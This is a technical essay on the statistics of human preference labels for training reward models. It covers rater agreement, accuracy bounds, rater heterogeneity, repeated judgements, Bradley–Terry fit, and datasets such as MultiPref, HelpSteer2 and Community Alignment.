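Two-to-two splits are almost twice as common when disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs than when it is spread evenly. Their frequency is six times the average of *p*²(1−*p*)². Combining this frequency with the agreement rate shows how much *p*(1−*p*) varies from pair to pair.

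If four raters split evenly on 15 percent of pairs, the best possible accuracy must lie between 78 and 82 percent. Without the fourth rater, the range would be 73 to 84 percent. At the lower end of the narrower range, 34 percent of pairs are coin flips and *p* is 0.92 on the rest. At the upper end, raters are unanimous on 27 percent of pairs and *p* is 0.75 on the rest.

Collecting more pairs would not help. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a given design would determine its value. Tian and colleagues prove that *t* labels per item contain no information about the distribution of *p* beyond its first *t* moments, which are the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p* to the power *t*. When the responses are named A and B arbitrarily, *p* is as likely to be 0.8 as 0.2. This symmetry fixes the first moment at one half and lets the third be calculated from the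 second, so a third rater adds no information about the distribution, but a fourth does.

Researchers often get around the problem by assuming a shape for the distribution. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) mentions two common choices: a limited number of distinct values, and a parametric family such as the beta distribution. With a symmetric beta distribution that gives 73 percent agreement, the best possible accuracy is about 80 percent, as it was with the bell curve of score gaps. But this single answer comes from the assumed shape, which data from two raters per pair could never disprove.

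Estimating *p* separately for each pair is worse when there are few raters. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the lowest achievable error from the share of raters who choose each label, and notes that one simple version of the estimate is biased. With three raters, the smaller share is one-third on split pairs and zero on unanimous ones, so it averages 13.5 percent at 73 percent agreement. That would put the best possible accuracy at 86.5 percent, above the maximum of 84 percent that the same agreement rate permits. The estimate is too optimistic because it counts every unanimous pair as having zero error, even though other raters in the pool might disagree.

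Inoshita met this difficulty in GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels with an average of 3.4 raters per text. Estimates of the lowest achievable error on seven emotion categories ranged from 26 to 39 percent, depending on the statistical estimator. The same classifier could therefore appear to have plenty of room for improvement under one estimator and almost none under another.

### When raters share a bias

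The analysis so far does not assume that raters choose for good reasons. If they prefer long responses, *p* includes that preference. Suppose that, on the 54 percent of pairs that were coin flips, each rater now picks the longer response 70 percent of the time. Agreement on those pairs rises from 50 to 58 percent, and agreement across the dataset rises from 73 to 77 percent. The raters are more predictable but no better at judging quality, and a reward model that learned to favour length would predict their choices more accurately.

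A shared preference for longer responses can also reduce agreement when the better response is shorter. If 80 percent of raters would choose the shorter response on its merits, but only 60 percent do because the other is longer, agreement on that pair falls from 68 to 52 percent. A shared bias raises the overall agreement rate when it mostly affects pairs whose responses are otherwise about equally good, or when it favours the response that raters already prefer.

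The identity fails when something links two raters' choices on a particular occasion, such as one seeing the other's answer. If this link raises the probability that both choose A from *p*² to *p*² + *c*, it raises the agreement rate by 2*c*. An average *c* of 0.02 would raise agreement from 69 percent to 73 percent, and applying the formulas to the higher figure would underestimate how variable the choices are.

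The order of the responses can link two raters' choices. Two raters who favour the second response as strongly as MultiPref's do will agree on 54 percent of evenly matched pairs if they see the responses in the same order, but on only 50 percent if the order is shuffled separately for each rater. Shuffling once per pair balances the labels across the dataset, but it doesn't remove the link because both raters still see the same order.

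The identity holds for any two raters drawn at random from the pool, even if the raters differ. With *p* = 0.84, it applies whether a typical rater chooses A 84 percent of the time or 84 percent of raters always choose A.

### What the rate leaves open about the logistic curve

None of the limits above depends on the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that each pair has a choice probability whether or not any set of scores could produce it. They show that Bradley–Terry scores fit only if each response to a prompt can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their numbers.

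That condition links the choice probabilities of different pairs. Suppose raters prefer A to B 75 percent of the time and B to C 75 percent of the time. Both sets of odds are 3 to 1, so the odds of A over C must be 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If raters choose A over C only 60 percent of the time, no set of scores reproduces all three probabilities. The agreement rate can't be used to detect this failure, because it averages over pairs regardless of which ones share a response. If each prompt has only two responses, the failure can't occur, because some score gap matches any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

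When the condition fails, training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones by a standard measure of distance between distributions. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. These scores may look reasonable but misstate how strongly raters prefer A to C.

Even if scores exist, the agreement rate does not show how the chance of a mistake depends on the gap between them. Sun and colleagues simulate raters by first writing the probability of a correct label as an unspecified function of the gap, then choosing a logistic curve with adjustable steepness. At zero steepness raters guess, and they approach perfection as it increases. Zhu and colleagues test their method on labels corrupted either by flipping each one with a fixed probability or by drawing them from a logistic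 curve. Flipping 16 percent of correct labels at random produces 73 percent agreement, and so can a logistic curve with the bell-shaped spread of gaps described earlier. With random flips, raters err equally often at every gap, while with the logistic curve their errors are concentrated where the responses are nearly equal.

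## Why disagreement between raters does not reveal its cause

The choice probability *p* describes a randomly drawn rater, so it averages over people who may differ. Each rater has a *personal choice probability*, *q*, which is the chance that they pick response A when shown the pair. Choice noise is largest when *q* is near 0.5, where the rater is about equally likely to pick either response. A rater with *q* = 1 always picks A. Rater heterogeneity is the spread of *q* across raters.

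Draw two different raters with personal probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. They agree with probability

$$q_1 q_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2)$$

Since the two raters are drawn independently, the average of *q*₁*q*₂ over all draws is *p* × *p*. The agreement rate on the pair is therefore *p*² + (1−*p*)², as before. This rate depends on the average of *q*, not on its spread.

Suppose raters choose between responses A and B. In one workforce, every rater picks A 84 percent of the time, so all the disagreement comes from choice noise. In another, 84 percent of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, so all the disagreement comes from rater heterogeneity. Two different raters agree 73 percent of the time in both workforces, so their agreement rate doesn't reveal the cause. Having the same rater judge the pair twice does, because the two answers match 73 percent of the time in the first workforce and 100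 percent of the time in the second.

Hiring more raters doesn't help, because each new person's vote goes to A with probability 0.84 in either workforce. A fourth rater per pair helps to show how *p* varies between pairs, but no number of single votes shows how *q* varies between people. (This assumes a large workforce. With 16 raters, drawing one person slightly lowers the chance that the next has the same taste, which would reduce agreement in the second workforce by about two points.)

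The economist Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks more generally whether inconsistent choices come from one preference imperfectly followed or from several preferences. Liang assumes that there are few preferences, and looks for the explanation that uses few of them and leaves few choices unexplained. A developer who doesn't want to make this assumption needs a different kind of data.

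### Asking the same rater twice

A rater with personal probability *q* gives the same answer twice with probability *q*² + (1−*q*)², or 1 − 2*q*(1−*q*). Repeat agreement on the pair averages this over raters. Write *V* for the variance of *q*, which is the average squared distance between a rater's *q* and *p*. The average of *q*² is *p*² + *V*, so the average of *q*(1−*q*) is *p*(1−*p*) − *V*. Subtracting the agreement rate from repeat agreement leaves

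$$\text{repeat agreement} - \text{agreement rate} = 2V$$

In a workforce between the two extremes, 80 percent of raters might pick A 95 percent of the time while the other 20 percent pick it 40 percent of the time. The average is still 0.84, and different raters still agree 73 percent of the time. The variance between raters is 0.8 × 0.11² + 0.2 × 0.44², or 0.048, so repeat agreement is about ten points higher, at 83 percent.

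The same identity gives a definite meaning to the question of how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people. Two different raters disagree as often as one rater disagrees with himself or herself, plus 2*V*. The share due to rater heterogeneity is therefore

$$\frac{\text{repeat agreement} - \text{agreement rate}}{1 - \text{agreement rate}}$$

In the mixed workforce, stable differences account for 36 percent of disagreement. For a whole dataset, the developer can put the average rates into the same formula. With 73 percent agreement and 85 percent repeat agreement, stable differences would account for 12 of the 27 points of disagreement, or 44 percent. Both rates must come from the same pairs and the same pool of raters. Repeating only easy pairs, for example, would inflate repeat agreement.

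The share matters for personalisation. A model without information about who is choosing can predict at most 84 percent of choices on this pair. Given each rater's tendencies, it could predict every choice in the workforce with fixed preferences and 88 percent in the mixed workforce, but still only 84 percent where everyone has the same *q*.

The identity assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given *q*, but memory can make them dependent. Suppose every rater has *q* = 0.84, but raters repeat their first answer from memory half the time. Repeat agreement then rises from 73 to 87 percent, and the formula attributes half the disagreement between raters to stable differences that don't exist.

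Timing and layout also affect whether a rater's choices look stable. The effect of a rater's mood looks like a fixed preference if they judge the same pair of responses twice in one afternoon, but like noise if the two judgments are weeks apart. A rater who always picks the response on the right is perfectly consistent if the developer keeps the order the same, but seems to choose at random if the developer shuffles it each time.

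### Raters with no preference

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the identity and extend the analysis to raters who have no preference but must choose anyway. They describe each pair by three quantities:

- The average direction of preference, μ, runs from −1 if everyone always picks B to 1 if everyone always picks A. It equals 2*p* − 1, so it is 0.68 when *p* is 0.84.
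- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the same measure between raters. The scale from −1 to 1 is twice as long as the scale from 0 to 1, so τ is 4*V*.
- The third quantity, α, is the share of occasions on which a rater has no strict preference, perhaps because the responses seem equal or impossible to compare. The model assumes that a rater who must choose on such an occasion tosses a fair coin.

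Their main theorem covers data in which nobody knows who made each choice and raters can't decline to choose. Such data identify μ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

$$\alpha \leq 1 - |\mu| \quad \text{and} \quad \tau \leq 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

When *p* is 0.84, the share of occasions on which raters have no preference could be anywhere from 0 to 32 percent. If they always have a preference, τ could be anywhere from 0, where all raters have the same *q*, to 0.54, where each rater's choice is fixed. The upper limit on τ falls as α rises, because when more choices are made at random, fewer can come from firm preferences.

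Two additions to the data would reveal the cause of disagreement. A repeated judgement by the same rater identifies τ, and a "no preference" button identifies α. The table shows why a developer needs both. In all four workforces, raters pick A 84 percent of the time when forced to choose, and different raters agree 73 percent of the time.

| Workforce | Repeat agreement | Share who would press "no preference" |
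|---|---|---|
| Everyone always has a preference, and it favours A 84% of the time | 73% | 0% |
| 84% always prefer A, 16% always prefer B | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone has no preference 32% of the time and otherwise prefers A | 73% | 32% |
| 68% always prefer A, 32% never have a preference | 84% | 32% |

Repeats and the button together can distinguish all four rows. Repeats alone can't distinguish the first row from the third, and the button alone can't distinguish the first from the second.

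A developer should respond differently to each of these workforces. More labels help with the first. For the second, the developer needs models that adapt to the user, or at least a decision about whom to favour. Where many raters have no preference, the developer might ask for more detail or drop the pair. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when two workforces produce the same choices, any test based only on anonymous forced choices gives the wrong answer at least half the time for one of them. A larger dataset or a better statistical method can't change this.

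The researchers tested a simple decision rule on simulated data. The rule had to sort pairs into three groups: one with little persistent disagreement (τ) and few missing preferences (α), one with high τ, and one with high α. All three groups had the same values of μ, so their forced choices looked alike. With only 512 anonymous choices per pair, the rule did about as well as guessing. With repeats it could identify the pairs with high τ, and with the button it could identify those with high α. With both, it reliably recovered all three groups.

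All the simulated raters behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment doesn't test whether real raters do. Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. People with no preference might follow a habit instead of choosing at random, which would shift μ and, if only some raters had the habit, raise τ. Raters with a slight preference might also press the "no preference" button to save effort rather than choose.

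Even when the assumptions hold, τ measures only how stable the differences between raters are. Saravanan and colleagues point out that those differences could reflect lasting values or different readings of the instructions.

Measuring τ for a single pair also takes many judgements. In the simulation, the group with little disagreement of either kind had τ and α of 0.02, and the rule's cutoff was 0.15. The researchers' formulas require about 9,000 repeated judgements and 36,000 anonymous ones to guarantee a correct decision on one such pair with 95 percent probability. These are worst-case guarantees, and the simulated rule worked with far fewer judgements. Estimating an average over a dataset also takes far fewer. With 1,000 pairs judged by two different raters and 1,000 comparable pairs judged twice by one rater, a developer can estimate the difference between the two agreement rates with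 a standard error of about two percentage points.

### Asking for a favourite among three

Some researchers propose changing the question instead of repeating it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each rater scores a response by weighing its features, such as length or politeness, and that the weights differ between raters. It aims to recover the distribution of these weights across the population.

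If each rater makes only one choice between two responses, even infinitely many raters are not enough to reveal why they disagree. Suppose half the raters have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first half prefers A with probability 0.9, the second half prefers it with probability 0.1, and the pooled probability is 0.5. The pooled probability is 0.5 for every other pair too, so the data look the same as if every rater were indifferent between the two responses in every pair.

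A choice among three responses can distinguish opposed preferences from indifference. Suppose half the raters score a short, a medium and a long summary −3, 0 and 3, while the other half score them 3, 0 and −3. The pooled vote between any two summaries is even. But when raters pick a favourite among all three, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula gives each summary a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. The medium summary then wins only about 5 percent of the time, because nobody likes it best. If all the raters were indifferent, it would win a third of the time.

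Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics for raters whose scores are weighted sums of known features. If the features vary enough and the developer assigns responses to raters without regard to their tastes, raters' favourites among three responses identify the whole distribution of weights. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result, assuming instead that scores follow a multivariate normal distribution across the population. Best-of-three choices then determine how scores for different responses are correlated, whereas choices between two responses leave infinitely many patterns of correlation possible and can't show, for example, whether the people who like A also tend to like B.

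In experiments by Chidambaram and colleagues, offering users three phrases instead of two brought a modest practical gain. Each simulated user had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice between phrases. A method that sorts users into types and trains a model for each predicted the two opposite types' preferences with 58 percent accuracy when users had picked from three phrases. With two phrases, accuracy was 52 percent for one type and 55 percent for the other. Models trained on larger datasets with the true types known reached 76 and 77 percent. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three phrases than with two, at 63 percent against 65.

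One favourite per person also can't show whether a taste is lasting. In the summary example, half the population could always want long summaries and half short ones, or each person could want long summaries on some days and short ones on others. Both populations choose the medium summary 5 percent of the time, so the developer needs more than one answer from the same person to tell them apart. Even identifying the mixture of tastes from best-of-three choices requires a model that specifies how a person with a given taste makes errors.

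Researchers could also identify one rater's weights from many varied pairwise choices by that rater. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, so this is impractical for a realistic reward model unless each rater answers very many questions.

Comparisons between pairs can reveal more if the developer assumes that there are only a few types of rater. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) considers a population of two types, each of which follows the Bradley–Terry model with its own scores. It reports that pooled choices generically identify both sets of scores if raters compare every pair among at least five items. "Generically" means that the result can fail in special cases that together have zero probability, such as the evenly balanced population with opposite tastes. A preference dataset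 with two responses per prompt has too few items to compare for each prompt, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

### When the winning response is worse on average

Stable differences between raters can affect which response a developer should want the model to produce. Suppose 80 percent of raters score A one point above B, and the other 20 percent score it five points below. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks A with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.007. Overall, raters choose A 59 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.007). But B has the higher average utility, because raters' scores for A are on average 0.2 points lower than their scores for B (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2).

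A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices gives A a lead of 0.35. If every rater had a gap of 0.35, A would still get 59 percent of the votes, and 0.35 would be the correct average. The fitted lead differs from these raters' actual average because the formula is S-shaped. Moving a rater's gap from −1 to −5 changes that person's utility a great deal but lowers the chance of a vote for A only from 27 percent to nearly zero. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the scores from such a fit as those of a "mythical user" and measures the damage as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility.

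The example treats a consistent choice as a strong preference, which is debatable. A rater who picks B 99.3 percent of the time gets a gap of −5, but might just be choosing British over American spelling and hardly care. The numbers measure intensity only if raters choose more consistently when they care more. A developer who rejects that assumption can't conclude that B is better on average, or infer from the 59 percent that A is.

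*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that anonymous choices cannot identify average utility. When raters differ, training on pooled choices ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a random alternative from the dataset. A compromise that no rater strongly likes can rank high on this measure. In one example, a third of raters score a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0, another third swap the scores for long and short, and the rest give the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The medium summary has the lowest average score, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others, but narrowly beats both in pairwise choices.

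The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer included. In another example, two equally common types of rater disagree about responses 1 and 2, and response 2 has the higher average score. Pooled training favours response 2 when a third response makes up 2 percent of the alternatives, but favours response 1 when the third makes up 4 percent. The raters are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the same mixture of responses would not correct the ranking.

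In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how to rank AI models by their average utility to users. Each sampled user compares two models' responses to a task several times, and the answers are independent draws from that user's own Bradley–Terry probability. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

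With *d* repeats, the data reveal only the first *d* moments of the distribution of *q*. Tian and colleagues proved the same limit for *t* labels per item, and here it applies to people instead of pairs. One judgement per user reveals the average of *q*. Two also reveal its variance, which is enough to calculate how much disagreement is stable. But average utility depends on the average of log(*q*/(1−*q*)), which no finite number of moments determines exactly. Aiyer and Shao construct pairs of populations that produce identical data at *d* repeats but have opposite rankings by average utility.

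The difference that can go undetected in this way shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. The necessary number of repeats is therefore proportional to log(1/Δ), so each halving of Δ adds only a fixed number of repeats. The obvious method, which estimates each user's utility gap and averages the estimates, needs a number of repeats that grows with 1/Δ². With few repeats, the estimate for a user whose true gap is near the largest allowed value can be too low but not too high, so averaging over more users doesn't remove the error.

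A better method rewrites the score gap as an infinite sum:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{q^k - (1-q)^k}{k}$$

Since *q*ᵏ is the chance that A wins *k* times in a row, the developer can estimate each term from streaks of identical answers. Aiyer and Shao's randomised version usually stops after a few repeats and compensates by giving the rarer long streaks extra weight. The developer must still be able to ask some users many times, but the average number of repeats per user and task stays constant however small Δ is. In one set of simulations with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, this average ranged from 1 to 2.24.

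Ordinary data collection rarely provides even this many. Aiyer and Shao note that by January 2024 Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and those votes covered different questions.

### When pooled choices do not fit one set of scores

Even if every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, their combined choices may not. Suppose half the raters score A three points above B and score B and C equally, while the other half score A and B equally and score B three points above C. When raters compare A with B or B with C, one group picks the response it scores higher 95 percent of the time and the other picks at random, so A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C equally often.

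A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two pairs gives a gap of 0.98 for each. The gaps add up to 1.95, so the model predicts that A will beat C 88 percent of the time. But every rater scores A three points above C, so the true figure is 95 percent. The model perfectly fits both pairs it was trained on, so only a direct comparison of A with C would show the error.

If the dataset includes all three comparisons equally often, the trained model predicts 76 percent for each of the first two pairs, instead of the true 73, and 91 percent for the third, instead of the true 95. Pukdee and colleagues tested this kind of misfit on simulated data. They altered a set of choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, then trained models on increasingly large samples. With about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with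 2.8 points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct.

They also state that pooled choices fit the Bradley–Terry model if and only if they could have come from drawing the chosen response from one distribution and the rejected response from another, independently given the prompt. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to appear as the chosen response than as the rejected one. A developer can satisfy the condition by generating good and bad responses separately. The condition may fail if someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. It is difficult to check on an existing dataset because standard tests of independence work poorly on data as complex as long text.

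A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model doesn't show that raters are alike. The model exactly fits Sun and colleagues' raters with fixed personal biases. It also exactly fits the population with opposite tastes, where it gives every response the same score.

A bad fit doesn't show that raters differ, either. In the example with three responses, each rater could instead choose A over B 73 percent of the time, B over C 73 percent of the time and A over C 95 percent of the time, perhaps by attending to different qualities on different occasions. The pooled choices would be the same. Asking raters to judge A against B a second time would distinguish the two explanations. They would repeat their first choice 60 percent of the time if they all had the same probabilities, and 70 percent of the time if half of them firmly preferred A and the other half chose at random.

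## Datasets in which several raters judged the same pair

MultiPref contains 10,461 preference pairs built from 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Two crowdworkers and two people who had passed an expertise screen judged each pair on a five-point scale, choosing a tie or a slight or significant preference for either response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 189 raters, while *RE-PO* (2025) reports 227.

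HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters from a pool of roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States. Raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The original release contained only combined scores and left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgements for both datasets. They inferred each HelpSteer2 rater's preference from the difference between the two scores, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

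### How often raters diverge

Zhang and colleagues call a pair *diverging* if its raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater marked a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24 percent do. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater significantly preferred one response and at least one other rater significantly preferred the other.

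These shares are in line with ordinary agreement rates. When two raters agree on 73 percent of pairs, three raters are divided on about 40 percent and four raters on about half.

Weighted kappa is less sensitive to the number of raters. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The prompts and rating scales also differ, so the lower figure for MultiPref doesn't necessarily mean its raters were less careful.

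After scoring the two responses, the HelpSteer2 raters also compared them directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for these comparisons. As with HelpSteer3, the researchers then discarded outlying answers, along with the 10 percent of pairs whose three closest answers were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

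Most of that increase comes from the filter. If three raters picked at random from the six options, which run from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, the filter would remove 72 percent of the pairs, but weighted kappa on the remaining pairs would be about 0.8. The raw kappa of 0.489 and the small share of pairs removed are therefore better evidence of agreement than the final figure.

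### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. The table gives the share of diverging pairs to which they assigned each cause. They could assign several causes to a pair, so each column adds up to about 160 percent.

| Cause | What raters may disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
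| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to include | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing because a request seems harmful | 16% | 0% |
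| Capabilities | Refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a false or broken response matters | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified task, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In a pair that illustrates verbosity, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53.

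The causes of disagreement vary with the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which are likely to elicit refusals. This probably explains why safety and competing refusals are among the causes in MultiPref but not in the HelpSteer2 sample.

Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Counting a match only when two people chose exactly the same set of causes, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. If chance alone would produce matches on 10 percent of pairs, a kappa of 0.59 means that they matched on about 63 percent. A second statistic, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

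This is respectable agreement for such an open-ended task, but it shows only that the researchers noticed similar things in the texts. Three people can agree that one response is seven times as long as the other and still be wrong to think its length divided the raters.

### Individual taste or error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75 percent of disagreements.

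The list of causes can't support that comparison because it doesn't include mistakes by raters. The "errors" category covers errors in the responses, which one rater may overlook and another may consider serious. If a rater clicks the wrong button on the necklace pair, the researchers will see a long response, a short response and a divided vote, and may well record verbosity as the cause.

The researchers also assigned causes only to pairs on which raters diverged. Responses often differ in length or format even when raters agree. If 38 percent of unanimous pairs also differed markedly in verbosity, the 38 percent figure for diverging pairs in MultiPref would not be evidence that verbosity causes disagreement. The researchers could check this by labelling a sample of unanimous pairs without seeing how raters had voted.

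Even where verbosity did divide the raters, each rater's preference may change over time. The same rater might choose the short answer about necklaces when pressed for time and the long one when curious. No rater in either dataset judged the same pair twice, so we can't rule this out.

There are still good reasons to take their reading seriously. People hold lasting views on when a model should refuse a request, and a beginner and a physicist will probably continue to want different explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The strength of the votes also supports this reading. A rater who sees little difference between two responses should usually mark a tie or a slight preference, so if disagreement came only from close calls, there would be few pairs where raters significantly prefer opposite responses. Such pairs make up 11 percent of MultiPref.

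The corresponding 15 percent in HelpSteer2 is weaker evidence, because raters scored the responses separately. Suppose two responses both deserve a 3, but each rater gives each response a 2, 3 or 4 at random. With four raters, this random variation alone would produce significant preferences in both directions on 12 percent of such pairs, which would look like strong disagreement.

*RE-PO* instead treats the same disagreement as a difference in reliability between raters. Its training method estimates each MultiPref rater's reliability and adjusts for it. With this method, one model's length-adjusted win rate on an automated benchmark rose from 36.7 to 41.1 percent. But a careful rater with unusual tastes would also receive a low reliability score, so the improvement doesn't show that the dissenting votes were mistakes.

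### Experts and crowdworkers

Comparing MultiPref's two groups of raters, experts and crowdworkers, is another way to look for stable differences. If the groups want different things, two experts should often agree with each other and disagree with two crowdworkers.

Jha shows that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 percent of pairs, contrary to the dataset creators' assumption that raters within a group do not vary. He also found that the experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2 percent of the 2,885 pairs on which the members of each group agreed with each other.

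Chance could produce a similar figure even if experts and crowdworkers did not differ. If four raters come from a single pool with 73 percent agreement and split into two teams of two, the teams will pick opposite winners on 7 to 11 percent of the pairs where each team is unanimous. The lower figure applies if every pair is equally hard, and the higher one if raters are evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest. The comparison is rough because MultiPref allows ties. A better test would be to regroup the same raters into mixed teams, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and see whether the teams pick opposite winners less often.

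Jha also found that the groups disagreed about as often when the two models were close in overall quality (48 percent) as when the models were far apart (51 percent), using his rule for breaking ties. If close calls caused most of the disagreement, the rate should have fallen as the gap widened. However, a better model can still write a worse response to a particular prompt, so the gap between models is a poor guide to how close a given pair of responses is.

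### Responses chosen to divide people

A dataset can reveal a difference in people's preferences only if the responses being compared differ in that respect. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both responses are secular, raters will choose between them on other grounds, and the dataset won't show this disagreement.

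Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) explain the design of their dataset, Community Alignment, with an example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They found that when a model generates four responses independently, on average only 15 percent of the sets include a response with traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion or family. When they asked for four responses representing "diverse values" in a single request, the share rose to 60 percent.

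In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, raters choose among three responses generated in this way and one default response. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Most of these comparisons have only one rater, because after the first turn each person writes their own messages. The researchers report 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. They must have counted some translations as separate prompts, since they prepared only 1,146 prompts in English. The prompts with at least ten raters account for at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11 percent of the total.

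The Community Alignment paper describes its dataset as the first preference dataset in which several people judge the same prompt, but MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did this earlier. Its larger contribution is having ten or more raters judge responses that differ in values. This makes it useful for studying what people disagree about, but not for estimating how much of the disagreement in an ordinary dataset comes from values, because ordinary responses differ less in values.

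Community Alignment also has better evidence about raters' reasons. Raters had instructions to rely on their own opinion rather than guess what the company wanted, and they explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. One rater preferred a response "for its measured advice". These explanations come from the raters themselves, whereas researchers identified the ten causes by reading the texts afterwards. The explanations don't show whether the same rater would choose the same response again.

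The researchers also checked for carelessness during training. In some tasks, only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, for example, the others might be a recipe, a joke and a message about a cruise. Each group of raters had to pass at least 85 percent of these tests before moving on. Since someone who isn't reading would pass a quarter of the time, a group that moved on could have guessed blindly on at most 20 percent of the tests. The researchers also removed more than 350 people for failing quality checks. These measures limit inattention, but a rater who easily rejects the recipe may still waver between two relevant answers.

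Before collecting the dataset, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people and found wide differences in values within each country. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among responses that included one at each end of a value dimension and a balanced one. The researchers scored these choices 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged them. Most people scored near the middle, but many scored clearly towards one end.

Some of that spread would appear even if nobody had a stable preference, because each person saw only about seven prompts for each of the two main dimensions. If everyone picked at random among the three responses, scores would cluster around 0.5, and a quarter of people would score below 0.3 or above 0.7. The survey is evidence of lasting differences only to the extent that the actual scores were more spread out than this.

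### The same pairs in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement depends on how researchers ask the question. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course and assigned two to each of 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. In one format, raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response or neither, and marked how large the difference was. Each rater judged the same pairs in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

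Raters agreed at similar rates whether they compared the responses directly or scored them separately. Their direct comparisons matched 59 percent of the time (a weighted kappa of 0.40), and the preferences the researchers derived from their scores matched 54 percent of the time (0.38). This is some evidence against the common belief that people compare responses more reliably than they score them.

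Raters mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev call an item ambiguous if its two ratings were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends more on the experimental design than on the items.

That conclusion is too strong, because a low overlap could also come from choice noise. Suppose the same 40 percent of items are open to dispute in both formats, and the two raters of such an item disagree 30 percent of the time. Each format would flag 12 percent of items as ambiguous, and the overlap would be only 0.30. To isolate the effect of the format, the researchers would have needed some raters to repeat the same format.

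The two measures of ambiguity also capture different kinds of disagreement. If one rater gives both responses a 5 and the other gives both a 2, they are three points apart on each response but agree that neither is better. A generous rater and a harsh one could therefore produce many ambiguous scores without disagreeing about which response is better.

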